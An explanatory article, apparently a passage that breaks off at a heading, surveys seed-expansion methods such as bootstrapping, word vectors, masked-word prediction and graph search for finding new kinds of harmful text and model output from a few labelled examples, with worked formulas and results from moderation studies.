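# Detecting new kinds of harmful model output from a few labelled examples: seed-expansion methods

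## What seed expansion does and why labelled examples are scarce

Seed expansion is a family of methods for finding harmful text from a few known examples, called seeds, which can be words or whole texts. A program searches a large collection for items similar to the seeds by some measure, people check the results, and the confirmed items are added to the seeds. Search engineers, researchers who study online hate speech and conspiracy theories, and companies that filter chatbot traffic have all used versions of this process.

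The usual alternative is a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort texts into harmful and harmless. Companies that run language models (the systems behind chatbots) use classifiers called guard models to check what users send and what the model returns. Guard models tend to work well on the harms in their training data, but they need a lot of that data. *WildGuard* (2024) describes an open guard model of the same name trained on 86,759 items. BeaverTails, one of the datasets used in *BingoGuard* (2025), has 330,000 pairs of a query and a response, with labels for 14 categories of harm. When a new kind of harmful output turns up, reviewers may have only five or fifty examples of it.

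### Where the shortage comes from

Labelled examples are scarce partly because harmful content is rare. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI built its moderation classifier. Among the user prompts OpenAI sampled, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats, so a reviewer reading prompts at random would read about 2,500, on average, to find one about self-harm. For some categories, OpenAI had so few examples at the start that it used a language model, GPT-3, to write the first ones.

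Once a guard model is in service, labels arrive mostly as complaints. Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) point out in *LiSA* that users report only occasional failures, that some reports are wrong, and that repeated retraining is often impractical. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at the Chinese security company Sangfor, report in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* that staff there used to collect and label fresh data by hand for every new threat, retrain, inspect the failures and start over. This took 40 to 90 hours per threat, and the team got through three or four threats a month. Updating a single shared model on a new threat can also make it worse at detecting harms it already covered, according to *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026).

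A guard model may not need examples of every new harm. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) removed four randomly chosen topics from a guard model's training data, then tested the model on prompts about those topics. On three of the four, it did about as well as a model trained on the full data. This result contrasts with *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which says that most guard models are tied to the categories in their training data.

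Sangfor's guard model did much worse, with an F1 score of 21.56 on false claims about territorial sovereignty, a category absent from its training. F1 combines misses and false alarms, and its maximum is 100. Eight openly available guard models scored between 0 and about 27 on the same test, although some were built mainly for English and their makers may never have counted such claims as a harm. A likely explanation for the difference is that deleting a topic from a broad dataset leaves closely related topics in the training data, whereas Sangfor's training data had no topics closely related to the sovereignty claims.

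Ming and colleagues then raised their score to 98.98 in their own tests, starting from at least 30 examples. The classifier still needed thousands of examples, so language models first expanded the initial set into about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples, and the classifier trained on a selection of those.

### The loop

Methods differ in how they measure closeness and in how much they leave to people, but most follow the same order:

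1. Choose the seeds.
2. Represent the seeds and all the candidates as vectors, that is, as lists of numbers that a computer can compare.
3. Find the candidates closest to the seeds.
4. Have people check them and throw out the wrong ones.
5. Add the confirmed items to the seeds.
6. Go back to step 2, or stop and train a classifier on everything collected so far.

Mahabal, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Query Safety at Pinterest*, ran the whole seed-expansion loop in a working product. Pinterest suggests searches to its users and wanted to stop suggesting ones about drugs, pornography and similar topics. In a test on drugs, the engineers began with 20 searches, including "meth head" and "cannabis sativa oil". They represented each search by the words in other searches from the same session. This handles ambiguous words well. People who type "instant pot meal" also look for recipes,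 so the search is placed among cooking terms even though "pot" can mean marijuana.

The 20 seeds grew to 15,670 searches. Five raters checked each search in a sample of 2,000, and a majority judged 1,986 of them (99.3%) to be drug-related. For the live system, the engineers started from known unsafe searches in every category and sent the 5,000 best candidates to raters, who found 97% of them correct. The confirmed searches became new seeds, and the next round found over a million unsafe searches, which the engineers added to a classifier's training data. Unsafe suggestions then fell by 90% in Pinterest's routine checks, while user engagement changed by less than 1%. These are the company's own figures. The ratings show how accurate the expanded list was, but not how many drug searches it missed.

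The idea is older than social media. It comes from information extraction, the branch of computing that pulls names and facts out of running text, where the loop goes by the name of bootstrapping. Riloff and Jones (1999), in *Learning Dictionaries for Information Extraction by Multi-Level Bootstrapping*, started from about ten seed words and a pile of unlabelled documents. Their program looked for phrases that surround the seeds, such as "headquartered in X" for places. It took whatever else filled the slot X as a new member of the list, and used the longer list to choose the next phrase. The score of a phrase was

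$$\text{score} = \frac{F}{N}\,\log_2 F$$

where N is the number of different items the phrase picks up and F is the number of those that match the list. "Headquartered in X" picked up four items in a set of news articles about terrorism, three of which matched, so it scored 0.75 × log₂ 3, or about 1.19. The formula rewards a phrase for being reliable and also for catching many members.

A few rounds later the program chose the pattern "shot in X", which added the Peruvian town of Jauja but also "head", "back" and "left side". Wrong entries like these lead the program to add more of the same kind, and the list moves away from its intended meaning (semantic drift). Riloff and Jones therefore kept only the five most reliable new entries from each run and restarted the search from there. Even so, all 4 entries in their list of weapons were correct after the first round, but only 124 of 244 were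 correct after the fiftieth. They still wanted a person to clean the final list, which they estimated would take a few minutes.

Riloff and Shepherd (1999), in *A corpus-based bootstrapping algorithm for Semi-Automated semantic lexicon construction*, likewise presented their program as an aid to a human user. Training a classifier, the last step of the loop, also dates from that year. Jones, McCallum and colleagues (1999), in *Bootstrapping for text learning tasks*, built a classifier from a few keywords per class and a hierarchy of topics. It put 66% of computer science papers under the correct topic, close to the rate at which people agreed with each other.

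### How close is close

Most later methods replace the surrounding phrases with learned vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers standing for a word, and a program learns it from a large body of text in such a way that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. A text embedding does the same job for a whole sentence or document. The common measure of closeness for both is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

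$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. As an invented example, suppose "ganja" has the vector (3, 4), "reefer" has (4, 3) and "lipstick" has (4, −3). All three have length √(9 + 16) = 5. For "ganja" and "reefer", the top is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. For "ganja" and "lipstick", the top is 12 − 12 = 0, so the similarity is 0. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated.

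There are two simple ways to turn this into a search. One accepts every word whose similarity to some seed passes a threshold. The other takes each seed's k nearest neighbours, the k words most similar to it, however low that similarity is. *LGDE* (Schindler, Jha and colleagues, 2024) tried both on posts from the social networks Reddit and Gab. The best cosine threshold was 0.774 with 50-number word vectors and 0.552 with 300-number vectors. The meaning of a given cosine therefore depends on the vectors, and anyone who changes them has to set the threshold again.

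### Precision, recall and F1

Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful items that the search flags. Take a collection with 200 harmful posts and a search that flags 100 posts, 80 of them harmful: precision is 0.8 and recall is 0.4. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two,

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

which here gives 0.53. The ordinary average would be 0.6; the harmonic mean stays nearer the worse of the two numbers, so a search cannot earn a good F1 by flagging three obvious cases or by flagging everything. Authors write F1 on a scale to 1 or to 100.

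A good expansion raises recall a lot and lowers precision a little. Riloff and Jones found roughly this pattern for place names on company web pages. The seeds alone had 11% recall and 98% precision. After a person removed the errors from the expanded list, it had 51% recall and 77% precision, so F1 rose from about 0.20 to 0.61. The recall figures are probably somewhat too high, because the test counted only names that at least one of the program's candidate phrases could reach.

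In the hate-speech test by Schindler and colleagues, by contrast, expanding the seed list made detection slightly worse. The test used 56,099 human-labelled posts and started with five slurs. Flagging every post that contained one of the five gave an F1 of 0.856, averaged over the hateful and harmless classes. Adding nearest neighbours lowered it to 0.846–0.850, and the threshold rule reached at most 0.852, because both methods let in many irrelevant words. The seeds were hard to beat because they were the most frequent keywords in that same collection, and 35.4% of the posts were hateful. Someone with five examples of a rare harm starts from a much worse position and may gain more from expansion.

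### What "new" can mean

Studies of new harms often mix three situations that call for different things from a search.

The easiest case is a new word for an old harm. Marijuana has dozens of names, and Pinterest's users also misspelled drug names, as in "marijuanna" and "schrooms". Word vectors can pick up these new words because they appear in the same contexts as the old ones.

Familiar harmful requests can also take new forms. Ming and colleagues encountered some that were rewritten in classical Chinese, wrapped in role-play or disguised in mathematical symbols. Extending a word list helps little, because a reworked request may contain none of the words that identified earlier ones.

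Some harms fall outside every existing policy. Their wording can be ordinary, and there is no seed until somebody notices the first case. Sangfor mostly learned of these gaps from customers, such as a bank that noticed requests for help with gambling. Ming and colleagues also tested AdaptiveGuard, a rival system that retrains when incoming text looks unusual. It adapted to the disguised requests but never retrained on the sovereignty claims or on misinformation that could cause physical harm, because nothing in the text looked unusual.

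Results on "unseen" categories need careful reading for this reason. Sangfor's score rose from 21.56 to 98.98 after somebody had named the category, described it and gathered the 30 examples, so the figure measures how well a guard model learns a harm that people have already discovered. Likewise, *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* deleted four topics that people already knew about, so they were new only to the classifier.

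### Posts, prompts and model output

It also matters who wrote the text and for whom. People write posts for other people and prompts for models. Prompts may include pages of instructions and worked examples. Model output is the model's reply. Datasets for guard models often contain more than one of these kinds of text. For example, the training set in *WildGuard* has 48,783 prompts alone and 37,976 prompts with a response.

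Most studies of word and graph expansion used online posts. Schindler and colleagues, for example, used posts from Reddit, Gab and 4chan. Pinterest searches are similar in that people type them, but they are only a few words long.

A classifier trained on public text can perform badly on a company's own traffic. Markov and colleagues trained one on about 90,000 public examples, taken from academic datasets and the web, and tested it on text from OpenAI's service. For self-harm it scored 0.063 on a measure that summarises precision and recall over all thresholds and has a maximum of 1. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the score to 0.086. With 60,000 labelled examples from the service itself, the score was 0.621. The service's texts were usually much longer than those in public datasets, many of which come from Wikipedia or Twitter. Public data alone worked better for hateful content,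 with a score of 0.417. These results are for classifiers, not word lists, but a company that uses a list grown from Reddit posts on a chatbot is also applying it to a different kind of text, so the list's precision on Reddit is a poor guide to its precision there.

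## Expanding a word list with word vectors and masked-word prediction

The two simple search rules, a similarity threshold and nearest neighbours, differ in how many words they add. Let S be the set of seeds, V the set of all words that have a vector, and τ the threshold. The threshold rule gives the enlarged list

$$E_\tau(S)=S\cup\{\,w\in V:\ \max_{s\in S}\cos(w,s)\ge\tau\,\}$$

How many words this rule adds is hard to predict. A seed word with many close neighbours can add hundreds, and an unusual one may add none.

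The nearest-neighbour rule limits the number in advance. If N_k(s) stands for the k words most similar to the seed s, the enlarged list is

$$E_k(S)=S\cup\bigcup_{s\in S}N_k(s)$$

With 50 seeds and k = 20, reviewers have at most 1,000 suggestions to read, and fewer if some seeds share neighbours. But every seed brings in 20 words even if only three of them are useful.

Either rule can run again on its own output. For the threshold rule, this means

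$$S_0=S,\qquad S_{t+1}=E_\tau(S_t)$$

until a round adds nothing new. By then the list holds every word that a chain of steps connects to a seed, where each step has a similarity of at least τ. Repetition finds slang that is close to other slang but far from all the original seeds. It also carries mistakes forward.

### How repetition causes semantic drift

As an invented example, take five words whose vectors have length 1 and lie in a plane, each 25 degrees further round than the one before: "ganja", "weed", "grass", "lawn" and "mower". The cosine of 25 degrees is about 0.91, so with τ = 0.9 each word brings in only the words next to it. Starting from "ganja" alone, the list grows like this:

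| Round | Word added | Similarity to the previous word | Similarity to "ganja" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | weed | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 2 | grass | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| 3 | lawn | 0.91 | 0.26 |
| 4 | mower | 0.91 | −0.17 |

An expanding word list can drift off topic when it picks up a word with two meanings. For example, a list of drug words might include a garden tool after four rounds because it picked up "grass", which shares one meaning with the words before it and another with the words after it. A stricter similarity threshold would not help, because "grass" is as close to "lawn" as "ganja" is to "weed", so any threshold that keeps out "lawn" also keeps out "weed". McIntosh and Curran (2009), in *Reducing semantic drift with bagging and distributional similarity*, give the example of a list of women's names that turns into a list of flowers once it includes Iris and Rose.

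The most direct remedy is for a person to remove "lawn" before the next round, as Pinterest's raters did with searches. Automatic remedies also exist, but the evidence for those below comes from names, common nouns and medical terms, not harmful language.

One of them is mutual exclusion bootstrapping, which James Curran, Tara Murphy and Bernhard Scholz introduced in 2007. It grows several lists at once, for example one of drugs and one of gardening terms, and allows each word to belong to only one of them. Like the program of Riloff and Jones, it works with the words surrounding a term and uses no vectors. Murphy and Curran, in *Experiments in Mutual Exclusion Bootstrapping*, describe each round as follows:

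1. For every context (the one or two words on either side of a gap), count how many members of each list appear in it.
2. Throw out contexts that occur with members of more than one list, and give each list its best remaining contexts, typically ten.
3. For every candidate word, count how many of each list's contexts it appears in.
4. Throw out words that more than one list would take, and add the best remaining words to each list, typically five.

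Stop classes, which are extra lists used only to absorb known strays, help further. In a test on web text with categories such as first names, companies and languages, they raised the share of correct words among the first 50 from 69% to 75%. For common nouns, the share varied widely by category: 96% for food and 92% for animals, but only 24% for feelings and 12% for cognition. Murphy and Curran attribute the difference partly to concrete nouns appearing in more consistent contexts. Drug names probably behave more like foods, and the vocabulary of a conspiracy theory may behave more like cognition, but their experiments did not cover either.

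Code words are a problem for this method because it assumes that each word has one meaning, and a code word has two. If a gardening list that starts from "mower" grows alongside the drug list, the method will either put "grass" under gardening or drop it because it fits both lists. That stops the drift, but the search may never find "grass" as a drug word.

McIntosh and Curran added a filter that compares each new candidate with the oldest and the newest entries in the list. For a candidate t and a list L of N words, they calculate

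$$\text{drift}(t,n,m)=\frac{\text{sim}(L_{1\ldots n},\,t)}{\text{sim}(L_{(N-m)\ldots N},\,t)}$$

The top of the fraction is the average similarity of t to the first n words, and the bottom is its average similarity to the last m. The program rejects t if the ratio is below 0.2. In the invented example, with n = 2, m = 1 and cosine as the measure, the program accepts "lawn", which has a ratio of 0.50, and catches the drift only at the next word, "mower", which has a ratio of 0.05. A higher cut-off would also reject "lawn", but when McIntosh and Curran tried higher values, their lists became much shorter.

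The test of the filter used ten categories of biomedical terms, with five seeds per category, and 16 million abstracts of medical papers. With n = 100 and m = 5, the precision of words 801 to 1,000 rose from 62.0% to 79.3%, and for antibodies alone from 41.5% to 87.5%. The precision of the first 200 words hardly changed. Running the filter only once, after the list was complete, did not improve precision, because other wrong words moved up to fill the gaps.

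The results of the same experiments depended heavily on the choice of seeds. McIntosh and Curran ran two bootstrapping programs ten times each, with different random sets of correct seeds. Average precision over the first 100 words ranged from 79% to 94% for one program and from 58% to 79% for the other, and seeds that worked well for one program did not reliably work well for the other. A score from a single set of seeds may therefore depend a good deal on luck. More seeds generally help. In Murphy and Curran's test on common nouns, going from 5 seeds per category to 100 raised the share of correct words among the first 50 from 22% to 59%.

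McIntosh and Curran also made use of this variation. They ran the program once with hand-picked seeds, drew 50 random sets of new seeds from its output, ran it again with each set and kept the words that appeared in the most lists. This raised precision for words 801 to 1,000 from 62.0% to 72.1% without further manual work.

### Training the vectors on the right text

All of these rules depend on the vectors, and a word's vector reflects its use in the training text. On Swedish websites critical of immigration, "svetsarn" (the welder) was a nickname for Stefan Löfven, then prime minister. Vectors trained on news or encyclopedia articles would probably place the word near other trades, while vectors trained on the sites' own comments might place it near politicians.

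New coinages are harder to find, because a word that never occurs in the training text has no vector, so no rule based on vectors can find it. Even a large collection of text from the right community can leave some words without vectors. Liang, Ng and Tsang (2023), in *Word embedding enrichment for dictionary construction*, trained vectors on 105 million comments from two Hong Kong forums, but 45 of the insults and swear words on their final list had no vector. Those 45 words made up 4.3% of all uses of listed words on the forums.

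For this reason, people who build such lists usually use vectors trained on text similar to the text they want to search. The Swedish project described below trained its vectors on the comments it was monitoring, and a German project used vectors trained on German tweets. The Swedish, German and Hong Kong projects did not try general-purpose vectors for comparison, so they do not show how much this similarity matters.

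### German, Swedish and Cantonese dictionaries

De Smedt, Jaki and colleagues (2018), in *Multilingual Cross-domain Perspectives on Online Hate Speech*, started with a hand-made dictionary of 100 hateful German words and expanded it automatically to 2,000. The additions included blends such as "refutschies", which they translate as "refusees". They report an F1 of 75% for the expanded dictionary. They recommend such a dictionary because it is easy to interpret, since a program can highlight the listed words for a human moderator.

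That F1 is hard to interpret because De Smedt and colleagues do not describe the test set or report precision and recall separately. It is also unclear whether the 75% refers to the words in the dictionary or to the messages that contain them. If it refers to messages, the dictionary may have done worse than a classifier in the same report, which had 84% precision and 84% recall on German far-right tweets, though the two may not have been given the same test. The report also gives no score for the original 100 words, so we cannot tell whether the 1,900 additions helped.

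*Monitoring Targeted Hate in Online Environments* (Isbister, Sahlgren and colleagues, 2018) describes a Swedish system for measuring hate against 23 national politicians in the comment sections of five websites. Psychologists and computer scientists read posts and noted terms in six categories, including anger, sexism and death threats. The program then suggested the 15 nearest neighbours of each term, and the experts accepted or rejected each suggestion. The word vectors came from about 3 million comments, 97% of them from a single site, so the suggestions mostly reflected that site's vocabulary.

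The program used the finished dictionaries to count how often a listed term stood directly before or after a politician's full name. Isbister and colleagues did not measure precision or recall, and they do not say how many suggestions the experts accepted, but they do discuss errors. One commenter wrote that they did not think Löfven was stupid, and the program counted this as hate. Another invited the government and Löfven to threaten a new election, and "threaten" was on the list. Expert approval cannot prevent errors like these, because the experts judge each word without the sentence it appears in.

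The program also missed comments that referred to a minister by nickname, first name or pronoun. It found no death threats, and Isbister and colleagues say they cannot tell whether there were none or the method missed them. Some of the counts are tiny. Mikael Damberg, the minister with the highest share of hateful mentions, had 2 out of 169.

Liang and colleagues began with 307 Cantonese swear words and insulting names, retrieved the 20 nearest neighbours of each, removed the wrong ones by hand and used the rest as new seeds. They repeated this until no new words appeared, which took 11 rounds for swearing and 15 for name-calling. After they removed words that merely contained other listed words, 1,956 remained.

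Liang and colleagues then tested whether they needed so many seeds by starting again with only 10 words drawn at random from the finished dictionary. After about 12 rounds, these small sets had grown to around 1,400 words on average, which covered 94.5% of all uses of dictionary words in the comments. With 100 random seeds, the search levelled off after about six rounds. The missing words were mostly rare ones that no chain of neighbours connected to the rest. These results are encouraging for anyone who has only a few seeds, but the 94.5% counts only uses of words in the finished dictionary, so it leaves out any insult that Liang and colleagues never found.

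The dictionary scored an F1 of 0.93 on comments that two coders had labelled, while the best of the classifiers trained for comparison reached 0.82. This comparison favours the dictionary because the coders marked a comment as uncivil if it contained swearing or name-calling, which is close to checking it against a list of swear words and insults. The classifiers also had only about 2,000 labelled comments to learn from.

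The way Liang and colleagues chose the test comments also makes recall look better than it would be on the forums. They took 2,000 comments that contained a dictionary word and 1,000 that did not. If 1,700 of the first group and 50 of the second were uncivil, recall in the sample would be 1,700/1,750, or 0.97. On a forum where nine comments lack a dictionary word for every one that has one, the same rates would give 900 uncivil comments missed for every 1,700 found, and recall would drop to 0.65. The reported precision of 0.94 is also puzzling. The coders found 1,707 uncivil comments among the 2,947 usable ones, so if about 2,000 contained a dictionary word, precision could not have been above about 0.88. The dictionary may have changed between sampling and testing.

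Liang and colleagues also asked 822 Hong Kong residents to rate some of the comments. A majority of raters considered 191 of the 341 comments that contained a dictionary word to be civil. The dictionary is therefore good at finding rude words, but it often flags comments that people don't object to.

### Why one vector per word hides code words

In all three projects, each word has one vector, however many meanings it has. That works for a term with only one meaning, such as "ammo" for bullets. It works badly for a code word, whose vector mixes the contexts of its hidden meaning with those of its ordinary one. As a rough approximation, if a share p of a word's uses have the hidden meaning,

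$$v_{\text{word}}\approx p\,v_{\text{hidden}}+(1-p)\,v_{\text{ordinary}}$$

The word "ice" can mean methamphetamine. In a simplified example, drug contexts point in the direction (1, 0) and frozen-water contexts in the direction (0, 1). If one use in ten is about the drug, the word's vector is (0.1, 0.9) and its cosine similarity to the drug direction is 0.11, too low for any sensible threshold to catch. On a forum where eight uses in ten are about the drug, the vector is (0.8, 0.2) and the similarity is 0.97. Training on the community's own text helps partly because it raises the share of uses that are about the drug. On a general platform, where most people who write "ice" mean frozen water, the method would still miss the code word.

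Newer language models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, compute a separate vector for each occurrence of a word. This separates the two meanings of "ice", but each word now has thousands of vectors, so there is no longer a single obvious similarity between "ice" and "heroin" to compare with a threshold.

### Predicting the word in the blank

*Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by using BERT for masked-word prediction, the task it was trained on, instead of comparing word vectors. Given a sentence with one word blanked out, BERT assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling the blank. A word that often fits where "heroin" stood may be another name for a drug.

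This method uses plain drug names, such as "heroin" and "marijuana", as seeds to find drug slang. Before the three-stage search, Zhu and colleagues train BERT further on the posts they want to search, so that its predictions reflect how people write there.

**Collecting sentences.** The program gathers every sentence that contains a seed and replaces the seed with a blank.

**Discarding uninformative sentences.** Many of the sentences give little information about the missing word. "Why is it so hard to find ___?" could be about drugs, jobs or gold, while a sentence about a former ___ addict is much more specific. To separate the two kinds without human labels, the program keeps a sentence only if at least one seed is among the model's five most probable words for the blank. Raising the cut-off above five made the results slightly worse.

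**Ranking the candidates.** For each word c in the vocabulary, the program adds up its probabilities over all the remaining sentences m:

$$w_c=\sum_{m}h_{c,m}$$

where h is the probability that the model gives to word c in the blank of sentence m. Suppose that three sentences remain and that "dope" has probabilities of 0.12, 0.05 and 0.08, while "pills" has 0.20, 0.01 and 0.02. "Dope" scores 0.25 and ranks above "pills", which scores 0.23. The sum rewards a word that fits many drug sentences fairly well over one that fits a single sentence very well.

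This largely avoids the problem with "ice". Its score comes only from sentences that originally contained a drug name, so posts about frozen water don't lower it. With a single vector, those posts make "ice" less similar to the drug words.

### How well masked-word prediction works

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on three collections of online posts, each with a list of known slang to check the answers against:

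- **Drugs:** 1.27 million posts from 46 Reddit forums about drugs and dark-web markets, written between 2008 and 2017. There were 33 drug names as seeds, and the slang came from a list by the US Drug Enforcement Administration.
- **Weapons:** about 311,000 posts from several earlier collections, with nine seeds and slang from online dictionaries.
- **Sexuality:** 2.9 million posts from the social network Gab, written in 2018, with 12 seeds and slang from an online dictionary.

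The table gives precision at k, the share of the first k suggestions that appear on the slang list. The simplest rival ranked words by their average cosine similarity to all the seeds. A variant first picked out words that were unusually common in the posts compared with Wikipedia. The table also gives results for the better of two rivals that arrange word vectors in a graph, and for the new method without its second stage.

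| Method | Drugs, first 20 | Drugs, first 100 | Weapons, first 20 | Weapons, first 100 | Sexuality, first 20 | Sexuality, first 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Word vectors, unusual words only | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Word vectors in a graph | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Masked words, all sentences kept | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
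| Masked words, full method | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.19 |

For drugs, a moderator who reads the first 100 suggestions finds 36 words from the slang list, compared with 9 for plain word vectors. For weapons, the advantage has almost disappeared by the hundredth suggestion, at 20 words compared with 18. Discarding uninformative sentences helps in most cases, but makes no difference to the first 20 suggestions for sexuality.

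Two other rival methods did poorly, but the test may have been unfair to them. One normally includes a round of manual checking, which Zhu and colleagues left out so that every method would run automatically. The other, which compares different collections of text, is sensitive to its settings. Zhu and colleagues could not reproduce its published results, even after they contacted its authors.

The precision figures for drugs are probably too low, because the official slang list is incomplete. Zhu and colleagues looked at ten of the highest-ranked suggestions that had counted as errors and concluded that only five were real mistakes. "Mushrooms" and "md", for instance, were drug terms missing from the list. They also accepted "alcohol" and "cigarettes", which are legal but appeared in posts about dissolving drugs in alcohol or combining cigarettes with PCP. A typical real mistake was "pressed",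 which describes how some pills are made.

They did not measure recall, because nobody knew how many code words the posts contained. Some words on the slang lists never occurred in the posts, and others may have occurred only in their ordinary sense, such as "chicken" (slang for methamphetamine) used to mean the bird.

The method cannot find some code words because it suggests only single words from BERT's vocabulary. It can suggest "Chinese" but not "Chinese tobacco", and Zhu and colleagues counted such partial matches as wrong. It can find an ordinary word with a new hidden meaning, but it would miss a newly coined word like "refutschies". Word vectors can find a newly coined word if it occurs often enough in the training text.

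The method also needs people to use the plain names, because without them the program has no sentences to start from. Zhu and colleagues joke that someone who kept writing "marijuana" on a drug forum might be taken for an undercover police officer. Adding known slang to the seeds would be one way round the lack of plain names.

The method worked less well on hate speech than on drugs, weapons or sex, producing many false matches in preliminary experiments with racial slurs. Zhu and colleagues suspect this happened because people in those posts used slurs loosely and interchangeably with general swear words, so almost any insult fits the blank. They do not know whether this limitation is fundamental. The false matches suggest that the drug results are a poor guide to the method's performance on hate speech.

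### Working out what a code word means

A moderator who sees "ice" on the list of suggested words still needs to know which drug it refers to and which posts use it in that sense. Zhu and colleagues built a second program for this, which gathers all sentences containing the suspected code word and blanks the word out. One classifier then discards the sentences that do not seem to be about drugs, and another guesses which drug name belongs in each remaining blank. The program's answer is the most frequent guess.

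Neither classifier needs human labels. The sentences that originally contained drug names supply both the examples and the correct answers, and random sentences from the same posts serve as examples of other topics. On a test set with equal numbers of drug-related and random sentences, the first classifier classified 90.1% of sentences correctly.

The program's top answer was correct for 20% of the drug terms, 33% of the weapon terms and 32% of the sexual terms. Random guessing would give 3%, 11% and 8%, and picking the seed with the most similar word vector gave 7%, 10% and 17%. The correct answer was among the top three for 38% of the drug terms and about two-thirds of the weapon and sexual terms. The top three answers could give a moderator a useful hint, but Zhu and colleagues did not test the system with moderators.

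## Expanding along a graph of words or accounts

Suppose that word A has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to word B, and B has a similarity of 0.8 to word C. A and C may still have a similarity of only 0.28. Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, worked out the limits. If the two known similarities are a and b, the third lies between

$$ab-\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}\quad\text{and}\quad ab+\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

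For a = b = 0.8, this gives 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 and 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. A similarity of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. If the step from B to C continues in the same direction as the step from A to B, A and C end up 74 degrees apart. If it goes straight back, A and C point the same way.

A search from A with a threshold of 0.7 misses C if the similarity between A and C is near the bottom of that range. A graph search can still find C. Each word is a node, and a link joins every pair of words whose similarity is at least 0.7, so a program that follows links from A reaches C through B.

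The same path can lead off topic, as it did from "ganja" to "mower" by way of "grass". Three links, each with a similarity of 0.8, can end at a word whose similarity to the starting word is −0.35. The repeated threshold rule treats a word ten links away like a direct neighbour. Most graph methods instead score each word by its connections or look for tightly linked groups, so a word with many strong links to the seeds counts for more than one at the end of a single chain.

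### Label propagation

Label propagation starts from a few words known to be harmful, which have a fixed score of 1, and a few known to be harmless, which have a fixed score of 0. Every other word starts at 0 and repeatedly takes the average score of its neighbours, with stronger links counting for more:

$$f_i\leftarrow\frac{\sum_j A_{ij}\,f_j}{\sum_j A_{ij}}$$

Here f is a word's score and A_ij is the strength of the link between words i and j, or 0 if there is no link.

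In an invented chain of four words, "ganja" is linked to "weed" with a weight of 0.9, "weed" to "grass" with 0.6, and "grass" to "lawn" with 0.9. "Ganja" is the harmful seed and "lawn" is the harmless one. In the first round, "weed" gets a score of (0.9 × 1 + 0.6 × 0)/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.60, and "grass" stays at 0 because both its neighbours were at 0.

| Round | ganja (fixed) | weed | grass | lawn (fixed) |
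|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Final | 1 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the program adds "weed" to the list, but the harmless seed keeps "grass" out. Without that seed, "lawn" would take the score of "grass", its only neighbour, and the scores of all three words would gradually rise to 1. But, as with mutual exclusion, the search misses "grass" as a drug word.

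### PageRank started from the seeds

PageRank, which Google's founders devised for ranking web pages, can do a similar job without harmless seeds. Imagine a walker who moves from word to word. At each step, the walker follows a link with probability d, choosing stronger links more often, and otherwise jumps back to a seed. A word's score r is the share of time the walker spends there:

$$r_i=(1-d)\,s_i+d\sum_j r_j\,\frac{A_{ji}}{\sum_k A_{jk}}$$

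The value s_i is 1 divided by the number of seeds if word i is a seed, and 0 otherwise. In ordinary PageRank, the walker jumps to any node at random, so the seeds get no special treatment.

On the same four words, with "ganja" as the only seed, the scores are:

| | ganja | weed | grass | lawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| d = 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

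The scores of "grass" and "lawn" fall with distance from the seed, and they fall faster when the walker jumps back to the seed more often. But with d = 0.85, "weed" outranks the seed because the walker can reach it from two sides. Words with many links, such as general insults, can therefore score well from almost any seed. A handful of labelled examples gives little evidence for choosing d.

### From a follower graph to code words

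A graph can also connect people, which can help find the community whose posts should train the word vectors. Taylor, Peignon and Chen (2017), in *Surfacing contextual hate speech words within social media*, used such a graph to expand a list of Twitter accounts before expanding a list of words.

They began with two white supremacist websites, the Daily Stormer and American Renaissance, which the Southern Poverty Law Center, a US civil rights organisation, tracks. They collected the article writers' names, looked them up on Twitter by hand and found 18 accounts. They then built a follower graph, with an arrow from each account to every account it follows.

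To find prominent accounts that the first pass had missed, they estimated each account's betweenness:

$$g(v)=\sum_{s\neq t}\frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}$$

For two accounts s and t, σ_st is the number of shortest paths from s to t, and σ_st(v) is the number of those that pass through account v. An account that connects many others therefore scores highly. Adding the followers of these additional accounts brought the graph to over 3 million accounts. Taylor and colleagues drew about 20,000 of them at random and downloaded their past tweets.

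This approach assumes that people who follow extremist writers write like them. But some followers may be journalists, opponents or people who rarely post, and Taylor and colleagues do not report what share of the accounts posted hate speech. They also give two sizes for the collection, over 36 million tweets in one place and about 400,000 in another, which would be 1,800 or 20 tweets per account. The method depends on accounts following each other, so it has no direct equivalent for text written by a language model.

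For comparison, they collected about 10 million tweets from Twitter's general stream and removed any that contained a known hate word.

#### Two kinds of word vector

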